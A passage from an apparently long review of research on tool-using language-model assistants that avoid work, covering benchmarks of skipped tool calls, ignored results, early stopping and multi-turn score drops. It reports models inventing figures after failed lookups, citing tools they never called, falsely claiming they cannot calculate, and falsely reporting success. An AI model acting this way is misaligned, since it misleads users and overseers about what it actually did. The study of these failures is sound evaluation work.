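Tool descriptions also make the prompt longer, and Kartáč and colleagues leave open whether the harm comes from the added length or from the model having to both write replies and produce tool calls. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation. When a prompt contains related but irrelevant material, a model with tools has to select evidence, decide on calls and combine the results all at once, and plain step-by-step reasoning can do better than the full tool setup.

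Length alone probably doesn't cause avoidance on the train task, because the models do well on the isolated prompt, which already contains the whole timetable. But irrelevant text may matter more than relevant text. Rodionov and colleagues found that a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%.

The fewer-domains ablation is the closest BOULDER comes to a test of clutter. The paper describes the effect as inconsistent, and it does vary across models, but the entire average gain comes from the three spatial tasks. Distance rises from 0.22 to 0.47, direction from 0.66 to 0.78 and shortest path from 0.32 to 0.39, while the average for the other five tasks stays at 0.63. Clutter therefore seems to matter mainly on the tasks where shortcuts and non-answers are most common.

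For distances, removing the train and attraction domains raises the average score to 0.47, the same as removing every tool, even though four tools remain. So the presence of tools can't be the whole problem. The effect of each change varies by model, however. DeepSeek V3.2's score rises from 0.04 to only 0.06 with fewer domains, but to 0.43 without tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rises from 0.40 to 0.83 with fewer domains and to 0.67 without tools. DeepSeek appears to avoid the computation when it has any tools at all, whereas Claude's avoidance appears to come from having irrelevant ones.

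Someone could test whether the extra text or the tools themselves lower the scores by replacing the seven tool descriptions with unrelated text of the same length. The scores would stay low if the extra text were the cause and recover if the tools were.

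## Skipped calls, ignored results and early stopping

In BOULDER, the search runs before the model replies, so the model only has to do the computation. In ordinary use, an assistant also has to do the search, and it can drop the work at any step. Suppose a traveller asks for the total cost of an evening train to Cambridge and a night in a hotel near the station.

| Step | How the assistant can drop the work | Example |
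|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to look something up | It answers without a call | It gives a fare without searching |
| Make the call | It answers before the call has run | It requests a train search and states a fare in the same message |
| Read the result | It ignores the result or adds to it | The search returns £23.60 and the reply gives £18 |
| Decide whether it needs more | It stops with part of the evidence | It finds a train but never searches for hotels |
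| Answer | It leaves out the computation | It has both prices but guesses the total |

BOULDER tests only the last row. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) covers the whole cycle and divides failures into three gaps: an agent may never investigate a tool, may investigate it without getting usable evidence, or may get the evidence but fail to use it correctly.

### Answering without a call

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each task has a system prompt, nine tools and a single question from the user. The model needs a tool in 750 of the tasks. The other 250 are controls that ask for common knowledge, so the model should answer them directly.

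The tools are stand-ins, and Soni chose their results to contradict what a model would probably guess. In one example, a share-price tool returns $247.83, while a model's training text suggests about $180. If the tool also returned $180, a reader couldn't tell whether a reply of "$180" came from the tool or from memory. When the tool returns $247.83 instead, a model is very unlikely to give that figure without using the result. An answer of $180 then shows that the model didn't use the result, though the figure could be memorized or made up.

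Soni distinguishes four failures:

- **Tool skip:** the model makes no valid call that actually runs.
- **Result-ignore:** the model calls the tool, but its answer doesn't use the returned data.
- **Output fabrication:** the model calls the tool but adds invented details, such as a date that the tool didn't return.
- **Unnecessary use:** the model calls a tool on a control task.

A rule-based program and two language models labelled each reply, and the majority label was used. The table shows the results for six of the models. The last column is a share of the control tasks, and the others are shares of the tasks that need a tool.

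| Model | Correct tool use | Tool skip | Result-ignore | Output fabrication | Unnecessary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

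Grok-4.3 had the lowest skip rate of the 19 models and Qwen2.5-7B the highest. Skips were the most common failure on the tool-required tasks for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Unclear instructions probably don't explain the skips. The finance prompt, for example, requires the model to call the relevant tool for any specific value and includes the sentence "Do not answer from memory."

However, Soni's label covers more than answers given without a lookup. It includes refusals and tool calls written as plain text, which never ran. The two language models that did the labelling also applied it to calls to the wrong tool. Llama-3.1-8B got the label on a fifth of the questions that needed a tool, but it also called a tool on almost every question that needed none. Wrong tools and malformed calls are therefore a likelier explanation than answers from memory.

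The test also allowed only one round of calls before the answer, so a model that began with a preliminary lookup could not make the expected call afterwards. The skip rates are therefore best read as upper limits on how often models answered without trying to look anything up.

The other 17 models rarely called tools on control tasks and got more than 95% of them right. This looks better than the result from Paturi and colleagues, whose models often failed easy questions when a related tool was present. One possible reason is that Soni's prompt includes an instruction to answer conceptual questions from training.

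Soni left two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, out of the main ranking because they made no clean calls on the tasks that needed one. In several cases they still wrote "Per", followed by the name of a tool, and gave a plausible value. A user would reasonably take such a figure for a looked-up one. (For Mistral-7B, the software that reads the model's calls may have been partly at fault.)

### Answering before the call has run

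The harness, the application that runs a model's tool calls, can also cause a missing call because it decides when a reply is final. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared the answers of 13 older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with logs of the calls that had run. The share of runs in which a model reported a tool's result although no call had run ranged from 0% to 42.5% across the models.

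In Gurram's harness, models wrote both their tool requests and their final answers as text, and the harness ended the run as soon as it found a final answer. The commercial models produced 469 runs with no executed call. In 462 of them, the model had requested the lookup but also wrote a final answer in the same output, before the tool could return a result.

A harness that paused the model after each request would probably have prevented most of these cases. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness but in 93.5% when it used its built-in call format. The skip rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness, so a developer who changes the harness should measure it again.

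### Ignoring a result, or inventing one

Most models in ToolFailBench used the value a tool returned. The 17 models other than the two Llama models ignored the result in only 0.7% to 5.5% of the tasks that needed a tool. They did so most often in finance, where their median rate was 12.2%, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. These medians come from the rule-based program, which is stricter than the majority vote. Soni suggests that models already associate companies with plausible share prices and market values, which compete with the tool's figures.

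ToolFailBench's tools always return a usable value. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) instead forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a useful result, however often the model retried. They used 1,024 questions about exact values in fictional systems, such as a bank balance or a stock level, so the answers couldn't have been in the model's training data.

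In one of their illustrations, a request for an account balance returns "#Zx!!". An honest reply says that the service returned an unreadable value. The researchers count three kinds of reply as dishonest:

- The model invents a balance, such as $4,182.30.
- The model repeats "#Zx!!" as though it were the balance.
- The model gives a false reason for not answering, such as being unable to access account balances.

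With a short prompt to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of the model's replies to the 688 questions within the tool's described purpose were dishonest. The rate excludes the other 336 questions, for which the tool did not offer the requested field, so a reply that the tool couldn't supply it was true.

The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool announced the failure. Each row below covers 86 replies.

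| What the tool returned | Status given by the tool | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A response without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date information or an unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| A corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| A redacted value | OK | 45.3% |

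The model was honest whenever the tool returned an explicit error. It went wrong only when the failure had to be inferred from the content of the result, most often when something else appeared in place of the value. The two highest rates may overstate the harm because they count repeated placeholders as well as invented figures, and a customer who reads that their balance is "[REDACTED]" will at least notice that something is wrong.

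These replies are not task avoidance, because the data were missing. But they show how readily a model can supply a figure without the data for it, much as some models in BOULDER invented departures to support a guess. Across all conditions, only one of 5,111 replies gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

False excuses were rare too. The published rates imply that only one of the 97 dishonest replies gave a false reason for not answering, while the other 96 asserted a value. Yet in BOULDER the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, said that it could not calculate distances. Sethi and colleagues gave it a tool whose description covered the request, whereas BOULDER has no distance tool. This difference fits the idea that models infer what they can do from their tools, although the forced call may also have discouraged excuses.

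Dishonesty rates were 12% to 25% with the prompts that come with three agent frameworks, so the researchers' own wording doesn't explain the behaviour. The evidence still comes mainly from one Gemini model. Another Gemini model did the labelling, and a person checked only 30 of its labels.

### Stopping too soon

Many requests need several calls, so an assistant also has to judge when it has enough evidence. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 tasks on real services such as search engines, databases and maps, connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for outside tools. Each task is a single user message and typically takes three to six calls. The model can choose from 10 to 25 tools, some of them irrelevant, and can make at most 100 calls. It passes if its answer earns at least 75% of the credit for a prepared list of facts.

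Scale AI, which built the benchmark, describes one task on its leaderboard page. A user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls and the date and location of their own most engaging advertising campaign. GLM 4.5 found the abstract but looked for the campaign in a store of notes about construction companies. When it found nothing there, it suggested that the user might need to check the advertising database directly. GPT-5 searched that database itself and found the campaign. The user could see that GLM 4.5's answer was incomplete, but not that the assistant could have found the campaign itself.

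A language model diagnosed each failed attempt by comparing it with a reference solution. o3 Pro, an older OpenAI reasoning model, answered without calling any tool in 40.1% of its diagnosed failures. Other models failed mainly through early termination, which means they understood the task but stopped before completing every step.

These percentages are shares of failures, so they can't be compared directly between models that fail at different rates. The fourth column below estimates early termination as a share of all tasks by multiplying the two columns before it. The estimate assumes one diagnosis per failed task, although the diagnosing model could list more than one.

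| Model | Tasks failed | Early termination, share of failures | Early termination, share of all tasks | Faulty synthesis, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4% | 41.4% | 12.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 17.0% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 21.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36.3% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 19.8% |
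| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 25.0% |

Early stopping accounts for two and a half times as large a share of Gemini's failures as of Haiku's, but the two models stopped early on about the same proportion of all tasks. Haiku's share is lower only because it failed so often for other reasons. Converting o3 Pro's share of failures to a proportion of all tasks in the same way, o3 Pro answered without any tool call on about 22% of them.

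GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never stopped early. Their more common failure was faulty synthesis, in which a model has the right tool results but combines them incorrectly, for example by averaging the wrong column. This is usually a mistake rather than avoidance.

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, early termination fell by almost eight percentage points as a share of all tasks, but the overall failure rate fell by only about two points. Faulty synthesis rose from about 2% of all tasks to 5%. Opus 4.7 may be finishing tasks that Opus 4.6 would have abandoned, but getting some of them wrong.

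The labelling may also explain part of the change. GLM-5.1, from a different company, has nearly the same profile as Opus 4.7: early termination accounts for 3.8% of its failures and faulty synthesis for 22.5%. Three companies may have fixed the same problem at about the same time, but the diagnosing model may also have labelled their newest models' failures differently. Either way, failures of every kind are becoming less common. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 passes 88.1% of tasks on Scale AI's leaderboard.

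MCP-Atlas has no paired test like BOULDER's, so it can't show that a model that stopped early could have finished. In some cases, the model may have stopped because it couldn't find the next piece of evidence.

Other experiments suggest that when models stop depends only weakly on the evidence. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), some questions relied on a source that failed three times and then recovered. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to answer without evidence, it answered 55% of these questions before receiving any real result. Agents that were told their action budget tended to use all of it. When the budget doubled, they answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made roughly twice as many calls to a failing source, but succeeded no more often.

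Coding agents often make the opposite mistake and continue when they should stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested them on repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove. In 98.6% of runs, the agent gathered enough evidence to recognize the obstacle, but in 33.5% it continued until its budget ran out. A model that makes more calls is therefore not necessarily better at judging when it has enough evidence.

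### Skipping without a conversation

Every task in ToolFailBench and MCP-Atlas has only one user message, so these skips and early stops must have causes other than earlier conversation with the user.

A single-turn task can still come with many more instructions or tools than one of BOULDER's isolated problems. Soni's finance prompt gives the model the role of a senior analyst, describes nine tools and adds a long list of rules. MCP-Atlas adds no behavioral instructions but offers many tools. The results are consistent with BOULDER's ablations, in which tools lowered some models' scores separately from the number of turns. The results don't show whether a conversation makes skipping more common, which only a benchmark with several user turns could test.

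### What a log of tool calls can detect

A missing call is fairly easy to detect because the harness runs the tools and can record each call. If an assistant quotes a departure time and neither the log nor the earlier conversation contains one, the time didn't come from a search.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) automates this check. The harness gives each call a signed receipt that the model can't forge, and a program compares the reply's claims with the receipts. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the program caught 94.2% of references to calls that had never run and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Real errors may be subtler than inserted ones, so the program would probably catch a smaller share of them. A similar check could catch Command A's apology about the train timetable, because the log would include the trains that the search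 returned.

A log can also reveal early stopping if someone has listed the lookups that a request requires. *Lightweight Tool Probing* scores a run by its coverage:

R = (1/N) Σ r

N is the number of requirements the user has stated so far, and r is 1 for a requirement if a suitable call returned a usable response for it, and 0 otherwise. If a traveller wants a train and a hotel and the assistant searches only for trains, R is 0.5. A stricter version also checks the inputs, so r is 0 for a train search on the wrong day.

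Having a language model read the log works badly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether models could spot agents that had falsely reported success. On logs of calls, the models scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to rely on how much the agent had done instead of checking what had changed. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.95.

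None of these checks would catch the model skipping a calculation that it should have done in its own text. Every BOULDER dialogue has a flawless log, whether the model calculates the distance or guesses 1.5 miles. Checking that each figure in the reply appears in a tool result wouldn't help either, because a correctly calculated distance doesn't appear there.

To find such errors, a program has to repeat the calculation. Basu suggests doing this for arithmetic, and *When May an Agent Stop* (Liu, 2026) requires it before an agent can report a task as complete. Each claim in the agent's answer must point to logged evidence, and a program must be able to reconstruct the value from that evidence. In a test on synthetic tasks, Liu's agent stopped early with an unsupported answer in none of 66 attempts, compared with 40 of 66 for another system.

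In the traveller's case, a program could compute the distance from the two places' coordinates in the search results. This would show that the 1.5-mile figure was wrong, but not whether the model had skipped the calculation or made a mistake in it.

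## Whether the gap appears on other tasks and in newer models

BOULDER covers only travel questions and models from 2025 or earlier. Other researchers have compared models in and out of conversation on mathematics, programming, search and restaurant bookings, in some cases using models from 2026. Nearly all found lower scores in conversation. But most of the failures they describe differ from those in BOULDER, so a lower score elsewhere isn't by itself evidence of task avoidance.

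### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The largest comparison on matched problems is in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first version released May 2025), which splits complete instructions over several messages. One example is a school problem in which a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to reach 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours.

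In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes. Another language model plays the user and chooses which piece to reveal next.

A third version joins the pieces as a list in one message. If a model does well on this list but badly on the split version, the rewording can't be the cause of the drop.

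Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks. They ran each instruction ten times in each setting, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. The averages below are calculated across the models from the scores in the paper. Scores are out of 100, but each task is scored differently, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Complete | Re-joined | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
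| Write a database query | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Write tool calls | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Solve a mathematics problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Write a caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarize documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Models kept 95% of their original score on average when the pieces were re-joined, but only 61% when they were split, which is the 39% drop the study reports. Split scores were lower than complete ones in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task, even though the scoring favours the split version, where a model can answer after every message and its best attempt counts.

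BOULDER's average fell from 0.90 to 0.54, also a relative drop of about 40%. The match is probably a coincidence, because the tasks have little in common and the models fail in different ways.

### Aptitude and unreliability

The repeated runs allowed Laban and colleagues to separate two ways of doing worse. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, or roughly its score on a good run. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or roughly the gap between a good run and a bad one:

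A = P₉₀(S)

U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)

Here S is the set of ten scores for one instruction. The researchers then average A and U over all the instructions.

Suppose two models both average 60 out of 100. The first always solves the same six problems out of ten, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves each problem in six runs out of ten, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

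Splitting the instructions made the models much less consistent, though they could still solve most of the problems. It lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. On the same split instruction, a good run scored about 50 points higher than a bad one.

BOULDER has only one reply per problem, generated with randomness turned off, so its scores can't show whether a model that apologized to the traveller would do the calculation on another run at ordinary settings.

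### Answering too early

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop to premature answers. After the user mentions 20 snowballs an hour and a target of 60, a model can divide and reply "three hours". That answer is wrong once the user mentions the melting, but the researchers found that models relied too heavily on their earlier attempts.

In two tasks, mathematics and programming, the timing of the first answer varied enough to study. The average score was 31 when the first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models did better when it came late, but the researchers didn't control the timing, so some of the difference may have other causes.

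In the split conversations, the model calculates before it has all the data, which is almost the reverse of avoidance in BOULDER, where it has all the data but doesn't calculate. If the model kept answering "three hours" after hearing about the melting, that would be a substituted answer, but the study doesn't measure how often this happened.

Command A was tested in both studies. It gave almost no distances in BOULDER's dialogues, but it scored 66 on the split mathematics problems, down from 94.5 on the complete ones, so it doesn't avoid arithmetic in every conversation. The split conversations didn't give the model the role of a travel assistant, which fits the earlier finding that the role, the tools and the turns can matter together.

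Laban and colleagues suggest that a task is vulnerable when each new message requires the model to revise its whole answer. They found no drop in a translation task, where each message added two sentences that the model could translate more or less separately. GPT-4o scored 35.9 on the complete document and 40.9 on the split one. Their explanation doesn't seem to cover BOULDER, where scores fall sharply even though the questions don't require the model to revise an earlier answer.

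### Requests that change

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested newer models in conversations where the user changes the request. The last message always completes a problem from an existing benchmark, so the original answer still applies. The researchers build the earlier messages backwards from that problem, using three kinds of change:

- The user reveals a detail late, such as being vegan.
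- The user corrects a detail, such as changing New York to Brooklyn.
- The user switches to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding one.

In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, over up to seven user messages. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, first alone and then in the changing conversation, for five of the nine models.

| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Programming |
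|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The mathematics scores come from 200 problems, the database and search scores from 100 each, and the programming scores from only 50. Small differences in the last three columns therefore mean little.

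GPT-5.1 scored zero on programming because it used most of its tool calls to explore the code. It was allowed 100 calls per user message and tended to use them all, but fewer than 4% of them edited or ran the code. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 were allowed 200 calls per message, which may be why DeepSeek lost nothing.

Many of the other failures seem to come from losing track of what the user wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request in the mathematics conversations, it was right 98% of the time after the user had added two late details, but 82% after the user had switched tasks twice. They don't sort the wrong answers by type, so some could be guesses. But four open models wrote longer replies to the database problems in conversation than when given each problem alone, whereas BOULDER's models wrote shorter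 ones.

Unlike BOULDER's models, these had their reasoning stage on by default. The stage doesn't seem to help with changing requests, since GPT-5.1 solved 82% of the mathematics problems in conversation with it on and 83% in its instant mode.

Newer models may lose less on mathematics when the user reveals details late. Two late details lowered GPT-5.5's score from 99% to 96%. In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 fell from 92 to 71 on split problems from the same benchmark, though those conversations revealed every detail separately. GPT-5.5 lost more on search, where two late details lowered its score from 65% to 46%.

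### Do extra turns matter by themselves?

Tack and colleagues also tried to separate the number of turns from the changes in the request, using GPT-5.1 and mathematics problems:

| Conversation | User messages | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 1 | 98.0% |
| One change of each kind | 4 | 87.0% |
| The same changes, plus three repeated messages | 7 | 87.5% |
| Two changes of each kind | 7 | 82.0% |

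Repeating messages did no harm, and the researchers conclude that changes in the request matter more than the number of turns. This seems to conflict with BOULDER, where adding earlier turns to the isolated prompt lowered the average score from 0.90 to 0.72.

The two results are compatible. The repeated messages extend a conversation that already has four turns, so the test doesn't show what happens when a model goes from one turn to several with the same request. Repeating a message also keeps the model on the same problem, while BOULDER's earlier turns involve other tasks, such as finding a hotel. Rodionov and colleagues found that a single unrelated exchange shortened models' reasoning.

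### Looser comparisons

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) compared nine models on three tasks. GPT-5 wrote the single-turn and multi-turn versions from separate templates, so the two versions match less closely than a split instruction and its original.

| Task | Single turn | Multiple turns |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer to five sentences | 76% | 40% |
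| Choose the right tool from six | 99.9% | 76% |
| Extract the date, time and party size of a booking | 98% | 92% |

The first task has the largest drop, but a model fails it by writing too much. In one example, the user asks for answers of at most five sentences, chats about other things for ten turns and then asks about the Byzantine Empire. The model answers in 13 sentences.

The second task is closer to tool use. A typical mistake was to choose the share-price tool again after the user had moved on to the weather, which is a wrong lookup rather than a skipped one. GPT-4o scored 99% in the longer conversations, while Qwen3 32B fell from 100% to 47%. Conversation length made little difference, as models chose correctly 76% of the time in six-turn conversations and 75% in 15-turn ones. The number of tools mattered more, and accuracy fell from 98% with two tools to 64% with five.

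The booking scores may be slightly too low. In the one example Myung prints, the user books a table for 7 pm and mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm. The model answers 7 pm, but the listed correct answer is 6 pm. Either the answer key is wrong or the two columns are swapped.

τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, compares an agent that works alone with one that works with a user. It doesn't isolate conversation well, because the user can act too. In the telecom tasks the user has 30 tools, according to Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*. Adding the user therefore changes who carries out the steps as well as adding a conversation. The simulated user also makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues note that the τ²-bench team found errors in 16% of their telecom conversations, and in 40% to 47% of those with an older simulator.

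### Benchmarks without a matched version

ToolTurns resembles ordinary use of an assistant more closely than BOULDER does, because the model runs the whole conversation. Each of its 2,620 problems starts with a vague request, such as "When is the next big game?" The assistant has to find out what the user means (in this example, a Lakers game), use the right tools, and then handle two follow-up requests from a simulated user.

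The best of nine agents, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of the requests but only 39.8% of the full dialogues. Most of that difference arises because all three requests in a dialogue must succeed. If each request had a 69.6% chance of success regardless of the others, all three would succeed 34% of the time (0.696³).

All nine models also scored lower on both follow-ups than on the first request. The table shows six of them. An agent "gives up" when it chooses an option to abandon the request.

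| Model | First request resolved | Second follow-up resolved | First requests with no tool call | Closing calls that give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 68.6% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7% | 62.0% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 67.6% | 57.5% | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65.2% | 49.0% | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.5% | 28.3% | 6.9% |

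Gholami and colleagues warn that the drop on follow-ups doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the follow-ups are different requests and may be harder. The language model that judges success is also given only the tool results for the current request. In one dialogue, Gemma 4 repeated a wallet balance that it had looked up for the first request, and the judge marked the figure as fabricated. A further problem affects GPT-OSS, which wrote a final answer as ordinary text instead of closing the request properly in 56% of its dialogues.

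The last two columns are the closest ToolTurns comes to measuring avoidance. GPT-5.4-mini handled 28.3% of first requests without calling any tool. It succeeded on only 44.3% of those, while its success rate on the others works out to about 63%. The cases without a tool call are tool skips, at least where the request needed a lookup, and there were no earlier requests to cause them.

A model can give up for reasons other than avoidance. In one dialogue, the user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, and the tool returned a list of brands that was cut off before Samsung. GPT-5.4-mini requested the same list again and then gave up, correctly saying that the list was incomplete. Claude Opus 4.8 tried other lookups, told the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from memory. The judge passed Opus on all three requests and GPT-5.4-mini on none. A model can get a passing score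 for an answer that doesn't come from the tools.

MultiVerse tests newer models on harder tasks. It simulates 35 services, such as Gmail and Stripe, with 809 tools in total, and the reference solutions use a median of 17 tool calls. Yang and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses. The best pairing, GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts. The best pairing with an open model, Kimi K3 in OpenClaw, succeeded in 52.4%.

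MultiVerse has single-turn and multi-turn tasks, but comparing their scores wouldn't measure a dialogue gap because the tasks are different and annotators designed each kind to be hard for a different reason.

The results show that newer agents are still inconsistent. Their average success rate was 49.2%, but they succeeded in all three runs of a task only 32.9% of the time. This average includes the single-turn tasks, so inconsistency doesn't require a conversation.

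Open refusals seem rare in these agents. Wrongful refusals, malformed replies and exhausted budgets are counted together in one category, which makes up 2.3% of failures. This figure doesn't cover avoidance in general, because an agent that skipped a lookup and reported success would fall into a different category.

### Evidence that points the other way

Ma and Liu found that models left work incomplete in single-turn tests. GPT-4o left out two of the five topics in a question about quantum mechanics, including Bell inequalities, which the prompt named. DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote 130 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay. Ma and Liu found no forgetting within a long conversation.

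For the long conversation, the researchers gave each model 12 facts to remember, such as a project's codename. Every user message then added 400 to 800 words of distracting text, and the model had to summarize the session or answer a question about it. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 facts correctly after 142 turns, when the researchers stopped, and DeepSeek still recalled them correctly after 200. When the user tried to change the codename, GPT-4o pointed out the original one and asked for clarification.

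The result makes it less likely that Command A had forgotten a timetable from a few messages earlier. But remembering a fact is much easier than calculating with it. The models also often repeated the facts in their summaries, so they could copy them from a recent message instead of the start of the conversation. The test had only one conversation per model and no isolated version.

Besides the translation task, some other paired results show little or no loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points on programming when requests changed, and Gemini 3 Flash lost less than one point on science questions after an unrelated exchange.

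### Which models have had a paired test

For each of six developers, the table lists the newest model these studies tested on matched problems and a newer model that appears only in ToolTurns or MultiVerse.

| Developer | Newest model with a paired test | Study | Newer model without one in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Tack and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tack and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
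| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | Tack and colleagues | Kimi K3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kartáč and colleagues; Tack and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-27B | Rodionov and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kartáč and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 |

The paired evidence on avoidance comes from older models. Of these comparisons, only BOULDER both matches the problems and describes guesses and non-answers, and its most recent models are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that they can lose track of a changing request, but not whether either model would guess the distance to a restaurant when it has both positions.

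Checking newer models for the gap would take little work. At BOULDER's original sample size, the distance task needs only 200 replies from each model, 100 in each setting.

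## What reduces avoidance, and at what cost

### Asking the model to take more time

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the system prompt. In the BOULDER dialogues, Kartáč and colleagues added one telling models to "take more time to think" when an answer requires reasoning. The average score rose from 0.54 to about 0.60, still far below the 0.90 that the models reached on isolated problems.

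The effect depended heavily on the model and the task:

| Model and task | Dialogue | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, distance | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B, direction | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, distance | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small, direction | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, ticket price | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, departure time | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, departure time | 0.81 | 0.26 |

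A developer who tried the sentence on direction questions with Qwen3 4B would probably keep it, but with DeepSeek it would ruin more than half of the answers about departure times.

The average gain may be small because the replies did not get longer. A model without a separate reasoning stage can take more time only by writing more. Telling the model to write out its working before answering would be more direct, but the researchers didn't test that.

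The cause of the gains is also somewhat uncertain. They are all in the three spatial tasks, and the average for the other five hardly changes. The fewer-domains ablation has the same pattern and nearly the same distance scores. Both changes give Claude 0.83, Qwen3 235B 0.75, Command A 0.45 and Qwen3 30B 0.43. Two unrelated prompt edits are unlikely to have such similar effects by chance. The two runs may share some other, unreported difference from the main dialogue run, in which case neither edit fully explains the better distance scores.

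More explicit instructions can also lower accuracy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, told models to reason in writing about whether they needed a tool before acting. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B from 21.2% to 55.7% on problems with three linked steps. But it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 83.1% to 47.9% on single-step problems, because the model wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

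Changing one word in a request can affect whether a model calls a tool. In the coding tasks of *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), asking a model to "write" a function often led to a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the function could produce a plain text reply, even though the task and the tool were the same. Changing a prompt takes almost no effort, but the developer then has to retest every task that the assistant handles.

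### Breaking the request into steps

*D-CORE* describes a way to train models to split a request into smaller tasks. The method is meant to reduce what the paper calls lazy reasoning, in which a model second-guesses itself at length but does little to break the problem down.

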